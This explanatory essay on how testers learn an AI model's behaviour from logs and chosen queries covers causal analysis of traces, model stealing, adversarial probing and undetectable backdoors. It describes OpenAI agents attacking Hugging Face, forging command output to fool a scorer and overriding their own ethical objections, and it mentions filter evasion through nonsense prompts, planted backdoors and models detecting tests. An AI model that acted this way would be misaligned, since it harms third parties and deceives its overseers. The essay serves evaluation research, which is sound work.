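A log sometimes contains many runs of one input, for instance because the operator generated several drafts. The tester can use these runs to answer some causal questions without resampling. Suppose the tester has 500 complete traces for the same message, system prompt and settings. In 100 of them, the model begins by writing that the other person is attacking it, and 40 of these end in an insult. Of the other 400, 40 end in an insult. The insult rates are 40% and 10%, a difference of about six standard errors.

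The model's input was identical each time, so only the random choice of tokens determined which opening it wrote. This makes the log a natural experiment, and the tester can treat the 30-point difference as the effect of that opening compared with the others.

This does not work as well for later sentences, because they depend on what came before. The tester would have to compare traces with identical text up to that point, and after a sentence or two there may be no such traces. Grouping traces with similar openings removes only some of the differences between them. In an extreme example from Macar and colleagues, a model decided whether to interview a job applicant. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a refusal 99% of the time, but it had almost no effect on the decision, which the earlier text had already determined.

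The interview experiment also shows that a large collection of traces can help explain differences in a model's decisions. Qwen3-8B read eight résumés for a mid-level IT job, under names that suggested different combinations of race and gender. The researchers generated 500 traces for each résumé and name, then grouped sentences with similar meanings. Without resampling, they estimated how much of the difference in decisions between Black women and white men could be explained by the kinds of sentence that appeared. The average was 77.5%, and the result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

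That analysis suggests most of the bias passes through the written reasoning, even though models almost never mention race or gender as a reason. But it may overstate the share, because a sentence that only announces the decision is also statistically associated with it. To estimate the effect of each kind of sentence, the researchers resampled once from every sentence and measured the change in the chance of an interview. Sentences describing the applicant as too senior often lowered it. Sentences that were more common for one group also tended to have the effects expected from the bias, though the correlation was only 0.25.

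### The motive of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) examines why, based largely on the agents' own traces. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

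The investigators' two main sources were a copy of an unauthorised message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with unedited reasoning traces, many of them millions of tokens long. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. To check the larger set, METR took 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. It found 93 of the actions and linked another six messages to agents in the set.

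In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had forged the output of a command to fool an automated scorer that they believed would read the transcripts. METR searched for signs that they had also manipulated their written reasoning for this purpose and found none, which makes the traces more useful as evidence than if the agents had written them for the scorer.

METR could not resample the decisions it most wanted to explain. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR could query and used to analyse the transcripts. Even with access to both models, METR would have needed the message board and the agent's software as they were at the time to repeat an agent's decision.

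To study why agents joined the attack, METR took 100 that joined during its busiest hour and had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons in their transcripts, allowing more than one per agent.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
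| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack in the test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the first two labels, so the counts cannot show which reason mattered more. GPT-5.6 Sol labeled the main motive as understanding or accessing the scorer for about 60% of agents, and as finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR warned that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, but concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" learning how the scorer worked rather than by stealing answers.

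The agents' situation supports this view. Many were already confident that nobody could complete their task in the intended way. They had also worked out how to calculate the answer it required, but believed the scorer would reject an answer they had not obtained properly. Stolen answers would have helped little with that problem, but information about the scorer might have. One leading agent also seemed to lose interest when others found no link between Hugging Face and the software in its task, which fits this view. But its transcript ended soon afterwards, so METR could not rule out that it had run out of budget.

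METR's researchers did not have time to check the labels carefully, and said they were less confident in this account than in those of simpler incidents. GPT-5.6 Sol had made errors elsewhere in the investigation and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It was also one of the models involved in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. Readers of the report have even less evidence, because OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty excerpts of the original reasoning, and METR had to paraphrase others.

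Another problem is that all 100 agents had joined the attack. If agents that stayed out wrote about the scorer just as often, interest in the scorer would not explain who joined. METR reports that more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board took part, which leaves at most 53 for comparison. A difference between the groups would be useful evidence, but something else in the agents' circumstances could have caused it.

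The transcripts are better evidence about ethical objections. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and METR found that such concerns rarely limited what they did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It is clear without resampling that writing down an objection usually did not stop an agent. The transcripts cannot show whether objecting made agents any less likely to join, or whether the quoted agent continued for the reasons it gave.

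OpenAI could test METR's conclusion by restoring the research model and resampling from just before agents decided to join. It could then compare runs in which the agent mentions the scorer with runs in which it doesn't. If agents joined about equally often in both, their statements about the scorer would resemble the self-preservation sentences in the blackmail scenario, which were common in the traces but had little effect on the outcome.

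## Why choosing the inputs makes a model easier to learn

A tester who can choose a model's inputs gets extra data and may also need far less computation to learn a rule the model follows. Even when a fixed record contains enough information to identify the rule, there may be no known method that can extract it in a feasible time. By choosing inputs, the tester may find the same rule in seconds.

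### Noisy parity

Suppose a model writes 1,000 random bits and then a one-bit label. The label is 1 if the bits in a secret subset of positions include an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise, except that the model flips it 10% of the time. For example, if there were only five bits and the secret positions were 2 and 5, the string 01001 would have the label 0 before any flip, and 01100 would have the label 1. In computer science, the task of finding the secret positions is called learning parity with noise.

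A fairly small record is enough to identify the true subset. The true subset correctly predicts about 90% of the labels, and any other subset predicts about half. There are 2^1000 subsets, but with 3,000 outputs the probability that any wrong one predicts at least 85% of the labels is less than 2^−170. The tester could therefore find the true subset by trying them all, if there were time. According to *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024), the number of outputs this brute-force method needs grows only in proportion to the number of bits, but its running time roughly doubles with each additional bit.

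A partly correct guess predicts the label no better than a coin flip, even if the tester has found 499 of the subset's 500 positions. If the subset has at least two positions, each individual bit is also equally common with either label, so a tester who looked for behavioural rules by comparing how often each feature occurs would find nothing. *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (2024) cites a proof that methods relying on averages of this kind need exponential time.

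Without the noise, the problem would be easy. Let s_i be 1 if position i is in the subset and 0 if it is not, and let x_i be the bit in that position. Each output then gives an equation:

label = s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀ (mod 2)

Without noise, slightly more than 1,000 outputs are usually enough to solve for every s_i by Gaussian elimination, which adds equations to remove the unknowns one at a time. If noise makes each equation wrong 10% of the time, the sum of two equations is wrong 18% of the time, and the sum of 16 is wrong 48.6% of the time.

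The tester could instead pick a set of equations and hope that the model flipped none of their labels. This works for shorter strings. With 100 bits, a set of 100 equations is free of errors about once in 38,000 tries, and the tester can check each solution against the rest of the record. With 1,000 bits, an error-free set turns up about once in 6 × 10^45 tries.

Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003), in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, found a better method. It searches a huge record of outputs for small groups whose bits almost all cancel when added, leaving a single 1. Because each group is small, adding its outputs increases the noise less. For n bits, the method needs 2^O(n/log n) outputs and about as many steps. When n is 1,000, n/log₂ n is about 100, which suggests about 2^100 steps, although the formula omits a constant that could change the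 exponent considerably. A later method by Vadim Lyubashevsky needs far fewer outputs but more time. In 2024 these were still the best known general methods. Researchers widely believe that a fast one is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

The size of the subset also matters. *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015) studies the case where the subset has only k positions. If the tester knows that k is 2, there are only 499,500 pairs to check, but if k is 10, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 subsets.

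### Choosing the bits

If the tester can write the 1,000 bits and have the model add only the label, they can check one position at a time. They set the first bit to 1 and the rest to 0. Unless the label is flipped, it is 1 if the first position is in the subset and 0 otherwise. They submit this input 19 times, take the majority label, and then do the same for each remaining position. Each majority is wrong about four times in a million, so the 19,000 queries fail to find the whole subset about 0.4% of the time. Kakade and colleagues describe the same trick.

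The tester used more than the 3,000 outputs that would in principle have determined the answer, but needed almost no computation. The record could not have supplied these outputs, because a random string of 1,000 bits practically never contains exactly one 1.

In this example, resampling would be enough, even if the tester couldn't choose the bits. The tester could take about 1,010 strings from the record and have the model write 19 labels for each. The majority labels would almost certainly all be correct, and Gaussian elimination would then give the subset. A record that happened to contain 19 labels for each string would work equally well.

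### Examples and questions

Researchers have long studied the difference between learning from examples and learning from questions. In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold considered a learner who sees an endless list of strings from an unknown language and guesses the language after each one. The learner succeeds if the guesses eventually settle on the right language.

Suppose every string in a language is a row of exclamation marks, and the language allows either rows of any length or only rows up to some maximum length. A learner who always guesses that the longest row seen so far is the maximum will never settle on an answer if there is no maximum. But a learner who at some point decides that there is no maximum will be wrong if the longest row seen so far was the limit. No strategy works in every case. A learner who can ask whether a particular row belongs to the language can succeed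 in either case, by asking about longer and longer rows and guessing that there is no maximum until the answer is no.

Gold allowed the examples to come in any order and with any frequency. His result therefore doesn't apply directly to a random sample from a model, where a string's absence from many outputs is some evidence that the model doesn't produce it. His result is also about what a learner can ever identify, whereas noisy parity is about how long the computation takes.

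In 1987 Dana Angluin published L\*, an efficient algorithm for learning a finite automaton, which is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string and outputs yes or no. The algorithm can request the machine's output for any string. It can also submit a complete machine to check whether it is correct, and if not, it receives a string for which the two machines give different outputs.

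For example, suppose the hidden machine reads 0s and 1s and outputs yes if the number of 1s is a multiple of three. The learner first tries the empty string, 0 and 1, and gets yes, yes and no. The machine must therefore have at least two states, one reached by the empty string and one by 1. The learner then tries 10 and 11, and gets no for both. All five answers fit a two-state machine that outputs no once it has read a 1. The learner proposes this machine and receives the counterexample 111, for which the correct output is yes.

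The strings 1 and 11 had looked equivalent because both give no. But adding another 1 to each gives 11 and 111, whose answers differ, so they must lead to different states. The learner now records two answers for each string:

| String | Answer | Answer after adding another 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | Yes | No |
| 1 | No | No |
| 11 | No | Yes |
| 111 | Yes | No |

The learner correctly proposes three states, one for each different row in the table, where adding a 0 never changes the state and adding a 1 leads to the next one, with 111 back at the starting state.

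The number of questions L\* needs grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the counterexamples. Kakade and colleagues describe L\* as strong evidence that interaction makes learning computationally easier, because learning the same machines from random examples appears to be hard.

The tester of a real model has no one to confirm that a proposed description of it is correct, so they have to check the description on test strings, which can miss rare behaviour. If a machine accepts only one secret 100-bit string, finding that string could take up to 2^100 tests, even if the tester can choose any input.

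### Hidden Markov models and low rank

Kakade and colleagues extended Angluin's approach to hidden Markov models, which generate sequences by moving at random between hidden states, as the even process does. Their tester supplies the beginning of a sequence, and the model returns a completion, which they call a conditional sample. With a language model, the tester can write any partial output, including one the model would never have produced, and sample completions of it.

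The method relies on a property called rank. For each length of beginning, there is a table with a row for every possible beginning of that length and a column for every possible continuation. Each entry is the probability of that continuation after that beginning. The rank of a table is the smallest number of its rows whose weighted sums can produce all the others. A distribution has rank r if none of these tables has a rank above r.

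A hidden Markov model with S states has rank at most S, because every row is a mixture of what would follow from each state. The rank can be much smaller than the number of predictive states. For example, the machine with states X and Y needs infinitely many predictive states but has rank at most 2. The noisy parity table at each length also has rank at most 2, because it has only two different rows, one for beginnings with an even number of 1s in the secret positions so far and one for beginnings with an odd number.

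The tables are far too large to write out, but the tester can store a few beginnings of each length as a basis. For each basis beginning and each possible next symbol, the tester also stores the weights that express the extended beginning in terms of the basis for the next length. This is enough to calculate the probability of any sequence, one symbol at a time. When the tester can obtain exact probabilities, Kakade and colleagues find the basis much as L\* finds states, by making predictions from the current basis, testing them on new sequences, and using each failure to improve the basis.

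With samples alone, their guarantee depends on a quantity they call fidelity, which is low when some of the differences between rows are too small to estimate well. Noisy parity with 10% flips has a fidelity of at least 0.32, so the method learns it efficiently. Some other hidden Markov models have extremely low fidelity, and the researchers left open whether conditional samples are enough to learn them.

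*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) gives an algorithm that provably learns every low-rank distribution from conditional samples, in time that grows polynomially with the rank, the number of possible symbols and the length of the sequence. The main difficulty is that small errors in the weights multiply. An error that doubled with every symbol would grow about a trillionfold over forty symbols. The algorithm chooses each basis so that no weight needs to exceed 1 in absolute value. After each symbol, it also corrects the estimate by solving an optimisation problem based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which stops the errors from building up.

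### Low logit rank

Real language models do not have low rank in this sense. The first few words of a recipe and of a post about bridges share almost no plausible continuations, so neither row helps to build the other. A thousand different beginnings would give a table of rank about a thousand.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found more structure in the logits. They centre the logits at each step by subtracting their average, so 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0 and −1. Their table again has a row for each beginning h, but it has a column for each pair of a continuation f and a next token z. Each entry is the centred logit of z after h followed by f. A model has logit rank d if no such table has a rank above d.

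The researchers built tables from up to 10,000 beginnings and 10,000 continuations, using models from the OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba families. Tables of much lower rank approximated them well. To see whether this would hold for larger tables, the researchers measured how quickly the singular values, which give the size of each successive component of a table, decline. The i-th value was roughly proportional to i^−α. If α is above 1/2, some fixed rank is enough for any chosen accuracy, however large the table grows, whereas below 1/2 the necessary rank grows with the table. α was usually slightly above 1/2, and for the OLMo model with 7 billion parameters it was 0.536. It was 0.374 for an untrained OLMo model, so the structure comes from training. But 0.536 is close to the threshold, and applying the result to all possible text means extrapolating from tables that cover a tiny fraction of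 it.

### Predicting an answer from unrelated prompts

If one row of the table is a weighted sum of others, a model's outputs for some prompts should predict its output for another. Golowich and colleagues tested this on the OLMo model with 1 billion parameters. They took 50 passages from Wikipedia as target prompts and found weights that expressed each one in terms of other prompts. To continue a target, they appended the text generated so far to each of the other prompts, computed the model's next-token logits, and combined these using the weights. They sampled a token from the result and repeated this for 15 tokens.

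In the harder version of the test, the other prompts were nonsense, made by shuffling tokens among Wikipedia passages. The continuations still generally reflected the content of the target. Their next-token probabilities were also closer to the model's own than those from several alternatives, including the same model partway through training. The researchers suggest that someone might use this to get around a filter for harmful prompts, since the filter would receive only nonsense.

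A tester could not do this with a log of unrelated prompts, even if it included every logit. To find the weights, Golowich and colleagues had to query the model on the target prompt followed by nonsense continuations. They then had to query the other prompts again with each new piece of text attached. They found similar relations between prompts in different models and expect that a second model could supply the weights, but they did not test this. If it could, the tester would still have to send the other prompts to the original model, but not the target prompt.

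### A guarantee for models of low logit rank

Low logit rank does not make a model easy to learn from a fixed set of outputs, because even a model of logit rank 2 can produce noisy parity. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) therefore lets the learner send the model any text and receive the logits for the next token. The paper proves that an algorithm with this access can learn any model of approximately low logit rank in polynomial time.

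The algorithm keeps a basis of beginnings for each length and a list of test continuations. It draws a text from the model and, at each token, looks for weights of limited size that reproduce the text so far from the basis. It calculates the weights for all the earlier tokens together, because errors would multiply if it went one step at a time. It then checks whether the weights also predict the logits after other continuations. If they fail on one, the algorithm adds that continuation to the list and starts again. Each failure reveals a new direction in which the rows differ. A table of rank d has only d independent directions, so the algorithm can fail at most roughly d times for each length. Once the checks pass, it can generate text without the original model.

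The researchers ran a simplified version on a small model trained on children's stories. The learned model, which had a rank of 4,000, produced readable but odd sentences, such as one about a baby bear who "was very upset, but he still soundly looked down the newspaper".

The theorem does not yet cover real models, because it needs the approximation error to be below about d^−9.5, where d is the rank of the approximation. On OLMo2-1b, the error for ranks between 5 and 500 fell only as d^−0.1. Each time the rank doubles, the theorem's error limit falls by a factor of about 700, but the measured error fell by only about 7%. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge the gap and do not know whether a better algorithm could remove the dependence on rank. "Polynomial time" can also be very long. Their proven limit on the number of queries grows with the 13th power of the text's length, which for a post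 of forty tokens is already about 7 × 10^20.

Many services return only text, and it is still an open question whether conditional samples are enough to learn models of low logit rank. Very unlikely tokens can matter when the algorithm combines logits, but they almost never appear in samples. Suppose one token's logit is 20 below another's. At temperature 1, it appears about once for every 500 million appearances of the other, so the tester would probably never see it. At temperature 10, the ratio is about 1 to 7, and the tester can estimate it from a few hundred samples and calculate the original difference. A tester who can choose the temperature as well as the input can therefore recover the logits with a reasonable number of samples.

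### What the theorems leave open

The hardness results are for the worst case, so they show that some models in a class are probably infeasible to learn from a record, but not that a particular model is one of them. Language models learn a great deal from fixed collections of text, and so do surrogates. Most rules that interest a tester probably depend on a few conditions, each with some visible effect of its own, unlike the positions in noisy parity. Still, someone who wanted to hide a signal in a model's outputs could choose a rule like noisy parity, so a tester who has searched a record thoroughly and found no pattern can't conclude that there is none.

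The guarantees for learning with queries have a different weakness. They limit the total variation distance between the learned distribution and the original, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to the same set of outputs. A copy within 1% of the original by this measure could be wrong about everything that follows a certain phrase, if less than 1% of the original's outputs contain that phrase. The copy could therefore lack a rare but dangerous behaviour and still meet the guarantee.

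None of these algorithms recovers the original model's internal computation either, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs for every input. L\* finds the smallest automaton that fits, and the algorithm for low logit rank produces a collection of beginnings, continuations and logits that need not resemble the original network.

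## Probing with chosen and adversarial inputs

The algorithms that learn a whole model from its answers need far more queries than a tester could send. A tester limited to a few hundred or a few thousand queries has to decide which questions about the model matter most and choose inputs whose answers would settle them.

### Changing one thing at a time

The simplest design is a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in one respect. For example, the tester could send the account "You have the load on that bridge wrong" and the same sentence with "right" in place of "wrong". Because only one word changes, any difference in the replies must come from that word or from chance. In the record, a difference could have other causes, because people who dispute a post may also differ from everyone else in their subjects, manners or history with the account.

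The tester runs both versions many times to rule out chance. If disagreement raises the rate of insults from 2% to 8%, about 200 runs of each version give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would take about 3,800 runs of each. Writing 40 pairs on different subjects and running each version five times is better than running a single pair 200 times, which shows only how the account reacts to that sentence.

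A pair can also differ in more ways than the tester intended. The word "wrong" turns the message into a dispute but also makes it less friendly. The tester can separate the two effects by adding one version that disagrees warmly and another that is rude without disagreeing.

Later inputs can depend on earlier answers. Suppose the tester has the account's system prompt, which is 64 sentences long, and wants to know which sentence leads to the insults. They remove half the sentences and run the test messages again. If the insults continue, the sentence is in the half that remains. Otherwise, it is in the half they removed. Six rounds leave one sentence, while testing them one by one could take 64. The method can fail if two sentences produce the insults only in combination, or if either of two sentences is enough on its own.

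### Three queries for the account

If the operator let the tester use the live system behind the 20,000 posts, three short experiments would answer questions the posts left open.

The log could not show whether disputes provoke the insults or the software adds a combative instruction when it answers people on a list of opponents. To find out, the tester can send 200 disputes and 200 matching friendly messages from senders the system has never seen, who cannot be on the list. If disputes provoke insults, the tester should get about 16 insults in reply to the disputes and 4 in reply to the friendly messages. If only the list matters, the tester should get none. The probability of getting none if disputes do provoke insults is about one in a billion.

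The posts could also come from either a model fine-tuned to be a retired engineer or an ordinary model instructed to act as one. To tell which, the tester sends "Who are you?" with and without the system prompt. Only a fine-tuned model should answer as the engineer both times. This test requires control of the whole input, so someone who can only reply to the account in public cannot use it.

The last query tests why the account replies more harshly to a second objection from the same person. The model may be rereading the conversation, or the software may keep a file on each person. The tester objects once, then objects again in a new conversation, sometimes as the same sender and sometimes as a different one. If the model only rereads the current conversation, it should treat each objection as a first one. If the software keeps a file, the second reply should be harsher only when the sender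 is the same. A person taking notes would produce the same pattern as a file, but could not answer 500 objections sent in the same minute.

### Choosing queries that separate the candidates

These queries work because the competing explanations predict different answers to them. The three surrogates described earlier made the same predictions for disputes about bridges, so a hundred more of those would not help the tester choose between them. For disputes about medicine, they predicted insult rates of 0%, 5% and 40%, so a hundred medical disputes would probably rule out at least two of them. All three could still be wrong, for example if the actual rate were 20%.

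Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, study this choice mathematically. Their tester wants to sort a new system into one of two classes, and has a collection of reference systems whose classes are known. For a query q, they measure how far apart the answers of two systems f and f′ are, and write the squared distance as

d²(q; f, f′) = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ(q) φ_ℓ(f, f′)

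Each ℓ stands for one way in which systems can differ. The number φ_ℓ measures how much these two systems differ in that way, and α_ℓ measures how strongly the query reveals that difference. Helm and colleagues call a query orthogonal if its α's are all zero, which makes it useless for the task.

If a share ρ of the available queries has an α of zero for some difference, then m queries chosen at random all miss that difference with probability ρ^m. When ρ is 0.7, this is 2.8% for 10 queries and 0.08% for 20. The paper proves that the chance of doing no better than guessing is at most the sum of these probabilities over all the differences, plus a term that shrinks as the number of reference systems grows, so extra queries cannot make up for having too few reference systems.

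The researchers tested this on three collections of language-model systems. In the first, they looked for copies of a small model whose fine-tuning data included politics. In the second, half of the system prompts contained a sentence telling the model to prefer natural, time-tested approaches. In the third, some systems could search a fictional company's restricted documents. With 80 reference systems, the error rate on the third task was close to zero using 10 well-chosen questions, but still above 10% using about 20 questions the method had rated as uninformative. Classification was better than chance even with questions that the researchers had written to be irrelevant. They suggest, for example, that a question about sport might touch on politics through betting laws.

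The method chooses the questions on which the reference systems' answers differ most. It does not use the systems' classes to choose, so if the systems differed more in persona than in the property of interest, it might choose questions about persona. Its choices also agreed only modestly with the researchers' own division of questions into relevant and irrelevant, scoring between 0.15 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

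A tester with logged pairs could use the same calculation to check whether the log contains informative inputs. They would build reference systems with and without the property, send them the logged messages and see where the answers differ. Messages about bridges would probably reveal little about a preference for natural remedies.

### Follow-up questions

Another way to get more from a query is to ask the model about its answer. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) asked roughly 50 yes-or-no questions after each answer, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" and "Are your responses free from bias?" They recorded the probability of "yes" for each question, then trained a linear model on these probabilities to predict whether the original answer was right.

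They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. For GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models at the time, the method scored 0.73 on school mathematics and 0.79 on programming problems. Asking the model a single question about its confidence in its answer scored only 0.55 and 0.52. When a service doesn't provide probabilities, the tester can estimate them by asking each question several times, which lowered the AUROC by less than 0.02 in one test with GPT-3.5.

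The same answers can reveal a hidden instruction. Sam and colleagues gave some copies of GPT-4o-mini a system prompt telling them to put bugs in their code, and the method distinguished these from normal copies with 100% accuracy. For copies told to answer questions incorrectly, accuracy was 92.6%. The linear model has to be trained on examples from copies with and without the instruction, so a tester would need to know roughly what sort of instruction to look for.

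The method does not require the model's answers about itself to be true. The probability that the model answers "yes" to the question about bias may vary with whether its earlier answer was right, even though a "yes" is no evidence that the model is unbiased. Sam and colleagues therefore treat the responses as abstract inputs to a predictor rather than as explanations of the model's behaviour.

### Taxi routes and detours

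Chosen inputs can also reveal weaknesses that don't show in ordinary outputs. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, each consisting of a starting intersection, a destination and a list of turns. One model learned from shortest routes, another from slightly altered shortest routes, and a third from random walks. All three chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

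Vafa and colleagues used a simple game to show that legal turns are weak evidence that a model has learned the map. Players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

They therefore tested whether a model treats two routes to the same place as equivalent. If two taxis reach the same intersection by different routes and have the same destination, the same turns are legal for both from then on. The random-walk model passed this test only about half the time, although it almost always distinguished routes that led to different places.

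They also forced the models to take detours by replacing some of their turns with other legal ones. With a 1% chance of a random detour at each turn, only 69% of the shortest-route model's journeys were valid. The random-walk model's journeys were valid 99% of the time without detours, and still 74% of the time when a random detour replaced three-quarters of its turns. This fell to 51% when each detour was the legal turn the model ranked lowest. The map that Vafa and colleagues drew from this model's routes contained streets running in impossible directions, so they concluded that the model had not recovered the real map.

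In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's law of gravitation. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law every time. This test requires permission to fine-tune the model, not just to query it.

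The explanation for the taxi results has since changed. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's internals and found an accurate map. The model's mistakes came mainly from losing track of the taxi's position on that map, especially when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up only 0.1% of the model's training, but repeated detours create them often. When the researchers strengthened the model's internal signal for the taxi's true position, its success rate on detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

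The original conclusion may still be right for the other two models, because Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the current intersection from those models' internals for fewer than a fifth of intersections. Vafa's detours showed that all three models could fail, but a model can make similar mistakes whether it lacks a good map or has one and loses track of its position.

### Searching for failures

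The lowest-ranked detours are a simple case of adversarial probing, in which the tester searches for inputs that produce a particular failure. Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-walk model made an illegal move on 8.5% of rides when they sampled starting points and destinations in advance and added no detours. When they used the model's own rankings to choose detours during the ride, it made an illegal move on 25.6% of rides.

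The comparison is inexact because the model sampled its turns at temperature 1 in the first test, while in the second it took its most probable turn unless the test forced another. Taking the most probable turn should reduce stray errors, so this difference probably does not explain the higher figure.

Neither figure is the failure rate in ordinary use. Even the rides without detours were unusually long, with destinations a median of 32 moves away, compared with 9 in training. If P(x) is how often input x occurs in use and r(x) is how often the model fails on it, then

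rate in use = Σ P(x) r(x)

where the sum runs over all inputs. An adversarial search looks for inputs with a high r(x), whatever their P(x). Suppose it finds a message that makes the account give investment advice 40% of the time. That proves the account can do so. If one message in a million has that wording, however, the wording accounts for only 0.4 pieces of advice per million replies. The total could be much higher if many other wordings have the same effect.

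The share of successful attempts in a search is even harder to interpret, because it depends on the searcher's skill, budget and starting point. Picking the input that failed most often can also exaggerate its failure rate. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 messages ten times each, and every message has a true failure rate of 10%. There is an 81% chance that at least one message will fail five or more times. The tester should run the message with the most failures again and report only the new results.

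Williams and colleagues found some evidence that adversarial tests predict ordinary use poorly. OpenAI keeps sets of real prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave. The researchers looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Results on these prompts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 7 cases, about as many as guessing would. Resampling replies to a representative set of conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12. The sample is small, but the difference is what one would expect if the adversarial prompts come from an unusual part of the traffic.

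A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. The rule of three does not apply, because the inputs are not a random sample of any traffic. The result shows only that this search, with this budget, did not find the behaviour.

### Backdoors that queries cannot find

Some behaviours are beyond any feasible search. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) considers a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client and plants a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the output when the input contains a secret signal. The company builds the rule from a digital signature scheme, the method software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature in a feasible amount of time.

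The altered classifier checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the backdoor controls the answer. Otherwise, the classifier behaves exactly as it did before. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two versions differ. The proof therefore assumes that forgery is infeasible, a standard but unproven assumption in cryptography. It also assumes that the tester has limited computing power and can only send inputs and read outputs. Under those conditions, the construction works for any classifier.

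The paper also describes backdoors that remain undetectable even when the tester has the weights and the training data. That result covers only certain learning methods based on random features and depends on its own cryptographic assumptions. Neither result establishes how common backdoors are, or that ordinary training produces them by accident.

The paper is about classifiers, but an operator could put a similar signature check in the software around a language model. The account might then behave normally for everyone except someone who signs their messages. A log could be more useful than queries here, because it would contain both the signed message and the unusual reply if the key's owner used the backdoor while the log was running. The tester still could not sign new messages, but could resend the logged one to see whether it had the same effect.

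### When the model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently because it has detected that it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of some behavioural tests. Metagaming here means reasoning about how the model's work will be checked or scored.

Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was aware of being tested. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test or real use. They also searched the original reasoning traces for statements that the model was in an alignment test and, separately, for metagaming. The simulated deployment in the table uses the method described earlier, in which a model writes a new reply to a real conversation. Scheming tests check whether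 a model covertly pursues its own aims, and reward hacking tests check whether it cheats to get a good score.

| Source of the conversation | Copy calls it a test | Trace mentions an alignment test | Trace contains metagaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
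| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The first column shows what the model could recognise when asked, which may be more than it noticed while working. Its copy seems to have relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. The other two columns count only thoughts the model wrote down, so they could miss unexpressed awareness. None of the columns measures how much the model's behaviour changed, although the researchers found that awareness was judged to affect its decisions more often in the alignment tests than in the simulated deployment.

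Records of real use have an advantage here because whatever wrote the 20,000 posts was probably not responding to a tester, whereas 400 near-identical messages about bridges in one afternoon might look like a test. The tester can reduce this problem by building minimal pairs from logged messages, changing one detail of each message and nothing else in the conversation.

Simulated deployment uses real conversations for the same reason, and it can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody thought to test for. The researchers found that an automated search of simulated conversations would have uncovered the habit of using a browser as a calculator, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. They showed this after the model's release, and for only one fairly common behaviour.

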